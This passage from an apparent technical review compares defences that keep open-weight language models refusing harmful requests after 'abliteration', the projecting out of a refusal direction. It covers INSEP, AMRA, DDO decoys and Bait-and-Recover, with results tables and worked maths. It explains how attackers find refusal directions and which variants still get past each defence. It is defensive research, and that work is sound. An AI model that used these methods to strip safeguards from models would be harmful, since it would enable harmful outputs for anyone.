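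They recommend adding ART to existing safeguards, although on both models ART alone resisted projection better than ART combined with SEAM or TAR. The combination is useful against fine-tuning, which ART alone does not protect against. Fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6 per cent of requests against the undefended Llama, 76.8 per cent with ART, and 43.0 per cent with both TAR and ART.

ART also made Gemma refuse 11 per cent of ordinary harmless instructions, up from none. But adding ART to a model already trained with TAR lowered such refusals from 13.5 to 5.0 per cent, so ART's effect on these refusals depends on the model's other training.

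### How much depends on the estimate?

The main objection to all three methods, raised by Brugere and colleagues, is that the resulting robustness "is tied to the estimate it was trained against".

The objection applies most directly to DeepRefusal, which trains against a single fixed vector. It applies less directly to ReFAT and ART, which repeatedly re-estimate the direction during training, with ReFAT also drawing new prompts each time. Both methods therefore train a model against many directions. But all of those directions are differences in means, so the training gives no assurance about directions that an attacker finds by another method.

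Xie and colleagues offer the best evidence against the objection. They attacked the defended Llama 3 8B with three other kinds of direction. Two came from the gradient-based search of Wollschläger and colleagues, one perpendicular to the usual direction and the other independent of it. The third was perpendicular to the boundary that a linear classifier draws between harmful and harmless requests. These attacks succeeded on 90.6, 46.8 and 66.9 per cent of requests to the undefended model, but on only 0.0, 0.0 and 1.3 per cent of requests to the defended one.

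Training against one direction can protect a model against others, at least on Llama 3. It doesn't always do so, since the attack that reached 36.9 per cent on Llama 2 needed only the ordinary difference in means, measured again on the defended model. Nobody has explained why the two models differ.

ReFAT has a weakness of the same kind. Some of the GCG prompts that still worked made the model answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues note that these contexts are very different from the plain English instructions they used to compute the direction, and suggest using more varied instructions. This might stop these particular attacks, but the defence would still depend on how well its instructions cover the prompts that attackers use.

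Coalson and Hong raise a related objection, that ReFAT and DeepRefusal strengthen the refusal mechanism a model already has instead of giving it several. In each round of their own method, they find a new refusal direction by gradient descent, remove it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without any of them.

These directions may not be perpendicular, so removing them one after another can put back part of a direction already removed. For example, if r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 1, 5), removing r₁ from x gives (0, 1, 5). Removing r₂ then gives (−0.48, 0.36, 5), which has a component along r₁ again. Coalson and Hong instead compute a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same space, put them in the columns of a matrix Q, and subtract QQᵀx from x. In the example, this leaves (0, 0, 5), which has no component along either direction.

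On average, six prompt jailbreaks succeeded against the trained models 1.6 per cent of the time, and the models still answered 88.5 per cent of harmless requests. A prompt jailbreak has to suppress several directions at once, which is hard to do with text alone. An attacker who has the weights can remove them directly, and can keep searching for more after the developer's last round of training.

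## Can the refusal signal be spread out or made too weak to find?

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART train a model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is removed. Other defences change how the model represents refusal. Some use longer or more varied refusals, which are meant to spread the signal so that removing one direction takes away less of it. INSEP instead shrinks the difference that the attacker measures between activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

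### Longer refusals

Many chat models refuse in nearly the same words whatever the request. Llama 2 7B, for example, answers questions about intercepting Wi-Fi traffic, organised shoplifting and breaking into cryptocurrency wallets with "I cannot provide" and a few stock phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity makes refusal easy to remove. They argue that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated pattern in the activations, which a single direction can capture.

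The Extended-Refusal method trains a model on refusals with three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a short ethical reason. When asked how to fake email addresses for phishing, a trained model explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and describes the harm phishing does. GPT-4o wrote these three-part answers to 4,289 harmful prompts for the training data. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to keep the model useful.

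An attacker usually estimates the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins. There, an ordinary model is about to write "I" or "Sorry" if the request is harmful and something else if it is harmless, so the activations differ. A model trained on extended refusals starts both kinds of answer with information about the topic, so its activations at that point should differ less. The refusal comes a few sentences later and can depend on both the request and what the model has written since, so the longer format could spread refusal over many tokens. Abu Shairah and colleagues also expect it to spread the signal over more dimensions of the latent space.

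They tested three models on 550 harmful questions. For each model, they tried every candidate direction and kept the one that reduced refusals most while leaving more than 70 per cent of answers coherent. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Refusals before the edit | Refusals after | Coherent answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
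| Llama 2 7B, Extended-Refusal | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Extended-Refusal | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Extended-Refusal | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

Refusal rates fell by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary models and by 3 to 9 points in the trained ones. The edit also did more damage to the trained models. All three lost some coherence, and two lost about 5 points on MMLU. Abu Shairah and colleagues see this as a sign that training had tied refusal to the model's general abilities. If so, an attacker who removes more of the refusal gets a worse model, which helps the defender.

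The experiment can't show that longer refusals caused the improvement, because it has no control model trained on the same harmful prompts with short refusals. Extra refusal examples alone accounted for much of ReFAT's improvement on Gemma 7B, so the 4,289 new examples could matter a lot here too. The scoring also favours this format. The judge labels answers as safe or unsafe, so an edited model that gave the neutral overview and then stopped would probably count as refusing. With a second judge, Llama Guard 3, refusal rates after the edit were between 89.3 and 94.6 per cent. These differed from the first judge's rates by up to 7.4 points, more than the 4 points the paper states, but with both judges the rates were far higher than for the ordinary models.

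Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the result to the distance between the average final-layer activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The edit reduced this distance by 38 per cent in the ordinary Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 13 per cent in the trained version, so the trained model could still distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The Llama 2 figures fit this explanation less well. After the edit, the distance was 83.3 in the ordinary model, which refused 20.7 per cent of requests, and only 61.0 in the trained model, which refused 92.7 per cent. The two models may scale their activations differently, but the distance alone evidently does not predict refusal.

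### Does uniform wording produce a single direction?

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tests the suspicion about uniform wording more directly, by varying the first word of the refusals. The argument starts with what refusal training does to a model's last layer. For a harmful prompt i whose target refusal begins with the token r_i, the gradient of the loss on that token is:

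g_i = −w_{r_i} + Wp_i

Here w_{r_i} is the output vector for the token r_i. The second term, Wp_i, is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for those tokens. A training step moves against the gradient, which brings the activation closer to w_{r_i}. Training therefore pushes the activations for all harmful prompts towards the same vector if every refusal starts with "I", and towards different vectors if the openings vary.

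To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets uses the stable rank. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix M, it is:

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The σ's are the singular values of M, in decreasing order. Each measures how far the vectors extend along one of the perpendicular directions that SVD finds. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line, and it rises as they extend more evenly in several directions. We can also apply it to the opening words themselves, by giving each refusal a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and zeros elsewhere. The formula then reduces to the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common opening:

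80 refusals that all begin with "I": 80 / 80 = 1

80 refusals divided equally among 8 openings: 80 / 10 = 8

The stable rank depends mostly on how many refusals share the most common opening. If 40 of the 80 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 2, however varied the other 40 openings are.

Labunets studied OLMo 2 1B, a small model for which the Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints from several stages of training. In the checkpoint from before refusal training, removing the estimated refusal direction had almost no effect. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model had a working refusal direction. Labunets then applied one small training step for each of 60 prompts and measured how the activations moved. Steps towards a refusal moved them along the refusal direction, on average, and steps towards a compliant answer or random English words moved them the opposite way.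 These movements had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3, close to those of the model's actual refusal activations. Beyond the average direction, the movements and the refusal activations overlapped only partly.

In another test, Labunets chose groups of 80 harmful prompts so that the dataset's refusals for each group used between 1 and 16 different openings. Groups with more openings had refusal activations of higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction reduced their refusals slightly less. But differences in subject matter could have produced some of the effect, because the groups contained different prompts and the model's own refusals were much less varied than those in the dataset.

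A fine-tuning experiment avoided this problem by using the same 40 harmless chemistry questions throughout, which the model did not refuse at first. Labunets trained separate copies to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared the copies once each had a refusal rate of at least 60 per cent. Copies with more openings again had a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction affected them less. Labunets also followed two copies through training, and removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the copy with 8 openings and 37.5 in the copy with 16.

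This is good evidence that wording affects the geometry of refusal, at least in this model. Varied openings are a modest defence, since a drop of 37.5 points is still large. Labunets tested only attacks that remove one direction, and the obvious attack on a signal spread over several directions is to remove several. The tested attacks did have an advantage, because Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test it. Labunets thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence.

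The experiment also suggests another explanation for Extended-Refusal's results. Its refusals start with an overview of the topic, so they are not only longer but also begin with different words for different topics. Comparing a model trained on short refusals with varied openings to one trained on long refusals that all begin alike would show which change matters more.

### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

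INSEP, by Brugere and colleagues, reduces a ratio that describes how easily one direction separates the two kinds of prompt. Let p be an activation's component along the difference-in-means direction r. The ratio is:

d = (mean of p for harmful prompts − mean of p for harmless prompts)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

If the means are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, then d = 4² / 2 = 8, and the two groups hardly overlap. If the means are 4.2 and 3.8 with the same variances, then d = 0.4² / 2 = 0.08, and the component gives very little information about which group a prompt belongs to.

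Shrinking all the activations by the same factor would not lower this ratio. Halving every activation in the first example would give means of 3 and 1 and variances of 0.25, and d would still be 2² / 0.5 = 8. To lower d, the model has to bring the means together or spread each group out. Training did both in a middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B. On average, the gap between the means fell from 2.13 to 0.09, and the standard deviation within each group rose from 0.39 to 1.33.

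INSEP re-estimates r from the prompts at every training step, as an attacker would after each change to the model. It calculates d at every layer and, by default, trains against the layer where d is highest. Training runs for 150 steps and adjusts only a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter.

### Choosing the prompts that are hardest to hide

Random harmful and harmless prompts might overlap well on average while a few kinds of harmful request remain easy to pick out. INSEP therefore draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at each step and trains on the 64 most separable of each.

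INSEP has to fix an axis before making this choice, because in a space with thousands of dimensions some direction will separate any small batch perfectly. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. It then takes the direction in which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the average harmless one. Each prompt has a single position on this axis, and INSEP searches for the two groups of 64 prompts with the highest ratio.

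Harmful prompts that sit close together can be a better choice than the most extreme ones, because scattered positions increase the variance and lower d. Suppose the harmless group has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and INSEP must choose two harmful prompts from positions 4, 5 and 9. The two furthest out, at 5 and 9, have a mean of 7 and a variance of 4, so d = 49 / 5 = 9.8. The prompts at 4 and 5 have a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 0.25, so d = 20.25 / 1.25 = 16.2.

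Brugere and colleagues sketch a proof that the best group always consists of neighbouring prompts on the axis. There are 65 ways to choose 64 neighbouring prompts from 128, so INSEP compares 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs of groups. An exhaustive search would consider about 10³⁷ groups of each kind.

### Keeping the model's behavior

Making d small is easy if the model may forget the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but then, as with ordinary concept erasure, it would also stop refusing. INSEP adds three terms to the loss that hold the model to its original behavior:

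L = λ_d (d / d₀) + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

The first term is the ratio divided by its value before training, d₀. R is low when the model gives a high probability to its original refusals of harmful prompts, and C is low when it gives a high probability to its original answers to harmless prompts. P is low when the model still refuses after a prefilled compliant opening. The λ's set the weight of each term. Brugere and colleagues leave out prompts that the original model handled wrongly, so that training does not reinforce its mistakes.

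To see what each part contributes, they retrained Qwen2.5 7B without one or two of the parts. Harm and the combined score both range from 0 to 1. The combined score is higher when harm is low, answers are good and knowledge is retained.

| Version of INSEP | Harm after mean-difference ablation | Harm after Heretic | Coherent answers, % | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.052 | 0.076 | 100.0 | 0.878 |
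| Random choice of prompts and layers | 0.110 | 0.066 | 99.3 | 0.856 |
| No refusal term | 0.263 | 0.156 | 99.1 | 0.798 |
| No term for compliant openings | 0.270 | 0.181 | 99.6 | 0.774 |
| No separability term | 0.381 | 0.439 | 99.6 | 0.705 |
| No separability term, random choice | 0.430 | 0.381 | 99.8 | 0.692 |
| No compliance term | 0.030 | 0.063 | 58.7 | 0.486 |
| No compliance or refusal term | 0.017 | 0.111 | 61.1 | 0.469 |

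Among the versions that still wrote coherent answers, removing the separability term worsened the results most, which supports the idea behind the method. Choosing prompts and layers adversarially added little to the combined score. The versions without the compliance term showed the least harm after ablation, but they were nearly useless because about 40 per cent of their answers were incoherent.

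The table also shows that overlap provides only part of the protection, and that plain refusal training provides a good share of it. Mean-difference ablation of the undefended model gave a harm score of 0.80. Training without the separability term or the adversarial choice lowered this to 0.43, about half of the complete method's improvement. That version was trained only on the model's own refusals and helpful answers, and on refusals after compliant openings.

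Brugere and colleagues found that their defence of Llama 3.2 1B also worked when they estimated the direction from CatQA, a set of harmful questions that they had not used in training. Removing this direction gave a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model, even though the two kinds of prompt overlapped less along it. Training also lowered the average cosine similarity between estimates from separate sets of prompts from 0.99 to about 0.8, so an attacker who repeats the measurement with new prompts gets a somewhat different direction.

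### Where does the distinction go?

A model that refuses selectively must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones somewhere. If both produced the same activations at every layer and token, the model would treat them the same way. Using varied openings leaves the distinction at the end of the prompt but spreads it over more directions. With Extended-Refusal, part of the distinction may appear only while the model is writing, after the overview. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured activations only for the prompts.

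INSEP is meant to remove the difference that an attacker would look for. Brugere and colleagues checked whether any direction in a defended Llama 3.2 1B still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Along the difference-in-means direction, AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.488, about what guessing would give. Along a second direction, which accounts for how much the activations vary, it was still 0.999.

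Both results can be true because a small difference between the groups is easy to detect in a direction where each group varies little. Suppose the two group means differ by 0.2 in one coordinate, where each group has a standard deviation of 2, and by 0.1 in another, where the standard deviation is 0.01. The difference in means points mostly along the first, noisier coordinate, so an attacker who uses that direction gets a d of about 0.008. Along the second coordinate alone, d is 0.1² / 0.0002 = 50.

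This fits the theorem behind LEACE, because INSEP reduced the squared distance between the means from 5.06 to 0.05 but not to zero. Training six times as long did not hide the distinction either, since the best linear classifier still had an AUC of 0.996.

Removing the remaining direction instead achieved almost nothing, with a harm score of 0.036, compared with 0.032 for the usual direction. Even in the undefended model, removing the direction that separated the prompts better gave a lower harm score than removing the difference in means, 0.40 compared with 0.54. Brugere and colleagues think that this direction reflects what a prompt is about rather than whether the model will refuse it, because it already separated the prompts at the first layer before INSEP training. A classifier can apparently use information that the model's refusals do not depend on.

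This rules out one place where refusal might be encoded but doesn't show where it is. Nonlinear classifiers could also separate the defended model's activations, with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher, so later layers may combine several components that no single direction captures. Refusal might also depend on a combination of a few directions. Brugere and colleagues suggest extending INSEP to reduce separation along several axes at once, but they have not tested this.

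The distinction could also be at another token. INSEP works on the last token of the prompt, but Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal earlier, at the last token of the user's request. A defended model could keep that signal and use it through attention when it refuses. Zhao and colleagues also found that Llama 2 7B still refused 85.3 per cent of harmful requests without the closing part of the template, so not every model needs that part to refuse.

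Brugere and colleagues found that nearby tokens carry some usable signal. When they let three attacks choose among the last five tokens as well as layers, the highest harm score against INSEP was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP to reduce separability at all five tokens lowered the highest score to 0.133, but took 500 steps instead of 150.

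## Can the attacker be led to remove the wrong direction?

INSEP leaves an attacker very little difference to measure between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. AMRA, Bait-and-Recover and DDO instead move or distort that difference, so that projecting it out removes something other than refusal.

### Refusal under an alias

AMRA, short for Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream. In its simplest form, it swaps one refusal direction r for a fixed random vector a, the alias. Where the original matrix wrote y, the edited one writes:

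y′ = y − r(r·y) + a(r·y)

The first two terms on the right are the projection an abliterator would apply. The last term adds the removed component back along a. For example, with r = (1, 0, 0) and a = (0, 0, 1), an output of (4, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 4).

Later layers still read refusal along r, so Truong also corrects the matrices that take input from the stream. Truong runs the same prompts with and without the aliases, then finds the small change to each matrix that best restores its original output. In the example, a corrected matrix would respond to the 4 in the third coordinate as it once did to the 4 in the first.

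Because the alias is fixed, an attacker can still measure the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which has only moved from r to a. The protection probably comes from giving each edited matrix its own alias. Suppose one layer writes refusal along (1, 0) and a later layer writes the same amount along (0, 1). An attacker who measures the stream after both layers finds the direction of (1, 1). Projecting that direction out of both layers' outputs changes the first to (0.5, −0.5) and the second to (−0.5, 0.5). These cancel after the second layer, but components between the two layers can still read (0.5, −0.5). Truong did not test this explanation.

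The results below are for the standard attack, with the direction re-estimated on the defended model. Higher refusal scores mean more refusal, and the benchmark scores are percentages.

| Model | Refusal score, no attack | Refusal score after ablation | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, AMRA | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | 74.1 | 56.2 |
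| Gemma 2 9B, AMRA | 7.20 | −1.31 | 69.3 | 33.6 |

AMRA raised the score after ablation by 2.16 points on Llama and 14.70 on Gemma. However, Gemma's score was still negative, and the model lost 22.6 percentage points on school mathematics. Truong attributes this loss to replacing four directions per matrix in Gemma, compared with one in Llama.

These scores don't show how many harmful requests the attacked models would answer. Truong reports harmful-output rates of only 1 or 2 per cent with or without AMRA, so those rates evidently describe unattacked models. The search for AMRA's settings used the refusal rate after an attack as one criterion, which makes the test less independent. Truong tested a single attack and acknowledges that iterative searches or nonlinear probes might get past the aliases.

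### Distorting one layer and repairing the next

*Bait-and-Recover* separates the activations that an attacker measures from those that determine the answer. It adds a few weights, called the bait, to one layer and a matching set, called the recovery, to the next. The bait distorts the activations between the two layers, and the recovery brings them back close to their original values.

The bait has at least two parts. One detects the signal that usually accompanies a harmful request and writes against the refusal direction, which shrinks the difference an attacker would measure. Another writes a tag orthogonal to the refusal direction, which the recovery layer can use for the repair. The recovery weights start out writing the opposite of what the bait wrote, and training then adjusts them for the processing between the bait and the recovery layer.

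Training uses three losses. The first is the squared distance between the harmful and harmless means, divided by the total variance of the two groups. This ratio is much like INSEP's, but it covers every direction at once. The second loss penalises any difference between the repaired stream and the original. The third penalises a bait that changes the stream by less than a fifth of its length.

The losses conflict because the easiest way to repair the stream is to remove the bait. Gao and colleagues therefore let the repair loss adjust only the recovery weights, and the other two losses adjust only the bait. They also train in two passes, first with bait in the odd-numbered layers and then in the even-numbered ones, because a single pass would let an attacker read nearly clean activations at every other layer. Afterwards, they merge the added weights into the model, so the released file looks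 like any other.

They tested the defence with Heretic, which searches for edits that reduce refusals while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible. Heretic measures that change by KL divergence, which is zero if the edit leaves the model's predictions on harmless prompts unchanged. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model still refused after the edit that reduced refusals most within each limit on KL divergence, first without the defence and then with it.

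| Model | KL up to 0.05 | KL up to 0.10 | KL up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 97 → 78 | 46 → 78 | 5 → 60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 → 67 | 11 → 60 | 8 → 33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17 → 84 | 5 → 67 | 2 → 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 → 82 | 3 → 82 | 0 → 59 |

At the middle limit, which Gao and colleagues treat as their main result, the average refusal rate rose from 16.25 to 71.75 per cent. The defence hardly changed scores on a revised version of MMLU, though Gemma 3 1B lost 3.9 points on a test of instruction-following.

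The defence made some attacks more effective. At the tightest limit, Qwen3 4B refused less with the defence than without it. Heretic can also use a separate direction for each layer. At the middle limit, the undefended Qwen models still refused 94 and 99 per cent of requests after such edits, while the defended ones refused 81 and 88 per cent. Gao and colleagues identify edits that apply one direction throughout the model as the main remaining weakness.

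The recovery layer can restore the refusal signal only if the distorted activations, at that token or earlier ones, still contain enough information to reconstruct it. The bait keeps a difference in means from detecting this information, but that is the only estimator tested, and another might detect it.

### A decoy at right angles

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) adds a false signal that is much larger than the real one. It uses the gated neurons found in the MLPs of most current models. Such a neuron computes two dot products with its input, passes one of them through a curved function called the gate, multiplies the results, and writes the product to the stream along a fixed vector. Muhamed and colleagues set both dot products to measure the refusal component, a = r·x, and have the neuron write along a decoy direction u that is perpendicular to r. The neuron then adds:

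s β a² σ(βa) u

Here s > 0 controls the strength of the decoy, β > 0 controls the sharpness of the gate, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. With s = β = 1, the decoy has a length of 0.27 when a = −1, 0.73 when a = 1, and 8.57 when a = 3, so tripling the refusal component from 1 to 3 makes the decoy almost 12 times as long. Harmful prompts therefore produce much larger decoys than harmless ones, and the difference in means points mostly along u.

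The edit is tiny. In the main Llama 3 8B experiment, DDO changed one neuron in each of nine layers. Muhamed and colleagues choose the neurons that write most weakly to the stream, since the model should miss them least. They estimate r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then adjust the decoy directions by gradient descent on four losses:

1. The refusal loss makes a refusal likely after a harmful prompt.
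2. The retention loss keeps predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model.
3. The confusion loss simulates the attack. It measures the difference in means on the current defended model, removes it, and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions.
4. The first-word loss makes openings such as "I" or "Sorry" more likely than "Sure" or "Here" after a harmful prompt.

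The first-word loss prevents training from producing a model that begins by agreeing to help and refuses halfway through the sentence. Such a model would satisfy the refusal loss, but once it has started to comply, it may well continue.

Muhamed and colleagues then removed or changed one element at a time on Llama 3 8B. The figures are percentages. The last column is the share of risky-looking but harmless requests that the model answered in full.

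| Version | Success rate of ablation | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1 | 94.8 |
| Random decoy directions | 72.3 | 99.6 |
| No confusion loss | 43.2 | 82.0 |
| No first-word loss | 41.8 | 90.0 |
| No retention loss | 22.4 | 86.4 |
| Decoy added to the neuron's old weights | 16.5 | 82.8 |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 15.3 | 79.2 |
| Complete DDO | 1.8 | 91.6 |

Random decoys gave little protection on Llama 3, so optimising the directions accounts for most of DDO's effect there. On Yi 1.5 9B, however, random decoys cut the attack's success rate to 2 per cent in a separate test. The developer must also choose whether to overwrite a neuron or add the decoy to its old weights. Overwriting worked far better on GLM-4, where the attack's success rate was 2 per cent compared with 48 per cent for adding, but far worse on Mistral 7B (42 per cent compared with 0). Muhamed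 and colleagues have no rule for predicting which will work.

DDO lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by 1.3 points and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. To correct the over-refusal, Muhamed and colleagues estimated a direction from harmless requests that the model had refused, and projected it out of the weights. The model then answered 99.2 per cent of the harmless requests.

DDO had a puzzling effect on Mistral when there was no attack. The share of its answers to harmful requests that contained stock refusal phrases fell from 58 to 18 per cent, but harmful compliance also fell, from 40.6 to 5.7 per cent. The defended model may be refusing in unusual words, or giving answers that neither refuse nor help.

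### What the overlap bound proves

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the attacker's direction can point towards refusal. They call this quantity the overlap, which is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to everything that causes refusal and 1 if it lies entirely within the refusal directions.

For an attack that removes one direction, the proof is short. Let the measured difference in means be D + S, where D is the decoy and S is everything else. The overlap is the length of the refusal part of D + S divided by the length of D + S. The decoy has no refusal part, so the numerator is the refusal part of S, whose length we can call ρ_R. The denominator is smallest when S points directly against D, and even then it is at least σ − ρ, where σ is the length of D and ρ the length of S. If σ is greater than ρ, then:

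overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ − ρ)

If the refusal contrast is 2, the decoy contrast is 10, and nothing else differs between the two groups, then ρ_R and ρ are both 2, and the bound is 2 / (10 − 2) = 0.25. The true overlap is 2 / √(2² + 10²), or about 0.20. The bound is higher because it covers the worst case, in which S opposes the decoy. Doubling the decoy contrast to 20 lowers the bound to 2 / 18, or about 0.11.

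When the overlap is small, whether refusal survives depends on where the attacker applies the projection. For example, if the average difference is (2, 10), with the refusal component first and the decoy second, projecting out its direction where the attacker measured it leaves (0, 0). This removes the refusal contrast along with the decoy, however small the overlap.

If a later layer writes a refusal signal of (2, 0) with no decoy beside it, the same projection leaves (1.92, −0.38), so 96 per cent of the refusal component survives. On this reading, the decoy protects refusal that the model writes separately from it, after an earlier projection has removed the decoy. The gate may also help a little, because the decoy grows with the square of a. A prompt with half the average refusal component would give (1, 2.5), and the projection would leave about 48 per cent of that component. But the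 averages of the two groups would still coincide.

Muhamed and colleagues do not describe their defence this way, but some of their results are consistent with it. They also tested a linear decoy, which is added in fixed proportion to the refusal signal wherever a layer writes to the stream. In the example, every refusal signal of (2, 0) would become (2, 10). The overlap would still be 0.20, but the projection would remove all of the refusal. In the real model, ablation succeeded on 92 per cent of requests. They attribute the defence's failure to the edit being linear, because the attacker's new estimate can then follow the change. Their explanation and the one given here both predict this result.

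They also recommend placing decoys at or before the layers that cause refusal. On Qwen3 8B, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of requests when the decoys were inside those layers and 35 per cent when they were in earlier layers. This fits too, but it is weak evidence because placing decoys inside those layers also halved the model's refusals before any attack.

The theorem has two other gaps. It assumes that decoys are perpendicular to everything that causes refusal, but DDO makes them perpendicular to only one refusal direction, and there may be several. Muhamed and colleagues also assume, as they openly state, that small overlap leads to low compliance.

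The bound can't explain the ablation results on its own, either. Random and optimised decoys have the same length where a neuron writes them, so the bound is about the same for both at that point. Optimisation might align the decoys from different layers so that they add up, or find directions that can be removed without changing the model's answers.

### One strong decoy or several weaker ones

If an attacker removes k directions, the bound has the same form, but σ becomes the strength of the k-th strongest decoy direction. When every decoy neuron responds to the same refusal component, all the decoys grow and shrink together, so they amount to one direction, whatever vectors the neurons write along.

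With a single shared reader, the attack succeeded on 4 per cent of requests when it removed one direction and on 39 per cent when it removed 16. To cover more directions, Muhamed and colleagues make the neurons respond to slightly different versions of r, so that the decoys vary separately from prompt to prompt. On Llama 3 8B, a single decoy neuron per layer produced a response 934 times as strong along its main direction as along the next. With four neurons responding to different versions of r, the ratio fell to 15.

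Using more decoys makes each one weaker. Large decoys disturb the model, so their combined strength is limited, and k equally strong perpendicular decoys can each have only 1/√k of the strength of a single one. A limit of 10 allows one decoy of strength 10 or four of strength 5, since 4 × 5² = 10². With a refusal contrast of 2, the four weaker decoys give a bound of 2 / (5 − 2), or about 0.67, against any attack that removes up to four directions. The single decoy gives a bound of 0.25 if the attack removes one direction, but no guarantee if it removes two.

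Another experiment on Llama 3 8B varied the number of decoy neurons per layer. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Directions removed | 1 decoy neuron | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 27 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

These results only partly support the trade-off. Using four neurons instead of one weakened protection against the removal of one direction, but eight protected better than four. At 16 directions, the improvement is only from 5 to 2 per cent. The 5 per cent for a single neuron also conflicts with the 39 per cent from the other experiment, and Muhamed and colleagues don't explain the difference. Small changes to r in this version may account for some of it.

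Removing two directions worked less well than removing one, which is also odd. The extra removals may have damaged the model, which would lower the success rate even if the model no longer refused. Muhamed and colleagues do not report the quality of the answers in this experiment, so the low figures are hard to interpret.

### Can the deception last?

A defence that depends on misleading attackers seems likely to fail once they know about it. Muhamed and colleagues base their informed attacker on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The closest thing to a key in DDO is the original refusal direction, which the attacker could easily measure on the undefended model but not as easily on the defended one.

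The defence held up moderately well in tests against this attacker. Increasing the attacker's prompts from 32 to 1,024 of each kind left the success rate between 6 and 12 per cent, because the decoy shifts the average itself and a larger sample only measures the shifted average more precisely. Attempts to find and reverse the edited neurons recovered some harmful compliance, but less than in an undefended model. The edits were not fully hidden, since the edited neuron still ranked first on the attacker's measure in three of the four layers that Muhamed and colleagues describe in detail.

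A defended model's refusal signal is harder to hide than a cryptographic key. A well-designed cipher gives an attacker no practical way to work out the key, but the model has to use its refusal signal every time it refuses, and the attacker can watch every step of the computation. Several of the attacks that Brugere and colleagues surveyed look for that signal using methods other than the difference in means. An attacker can also measure again after each removal.

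The attacker also has the advantage of time, because a model released today has to withstand estimators invented later. Only one person has to succeed and share the edited model.

Muhamed and colleagues accept that determined attackers can get past DDO and describe it as a "cost-raising hardening layer". Making attacks harder is a reasonable goal if most people who abliterate models run a public tool with its default settings. But if the developer of such a tool added a better estimator, every user would benefit. An improvement could spread quickly, since more than 3,000 models had been made with Heretic by May 2026, according to its documentation as cited by Gao and colleagues.

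Truong notes that AMRA makes the refusal direction harder to find but doesn't make refusal more robust, and suggests combining it with a method that does. An attacker who got past the aliases would then still face a model trained to refuse without its usual refusal direction. Truong leaves this combination to future work.

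## How do the defences compare on the same tests?

Most results come from papers that each tested one defence in their own way, usually against a single projection attack, so their figures cannot be used to rank the defences. Of the earlier papers that Brugere and colleagues surveyed, only one measured whether answers were coherent, and none measured whether they addressed the question. Two groups have now run several defences through a common set of tests, each to see how its own new defence compares.

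### Seven defences and five attacks

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Three of these defences (ReFAT, ART and AMRA) target abliteration. The other three are circuit breakers, LAT and Booster (a defence against harmful fine-tuning), which the researchers included in case they also protected against abliteration.

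Four of the five attacks edit the weights: the ordinary projection, the affine edit, an attack that removes several local directions at once, and Heretic's automated search. The fifth, prefilling, leaves the weights unchanged.

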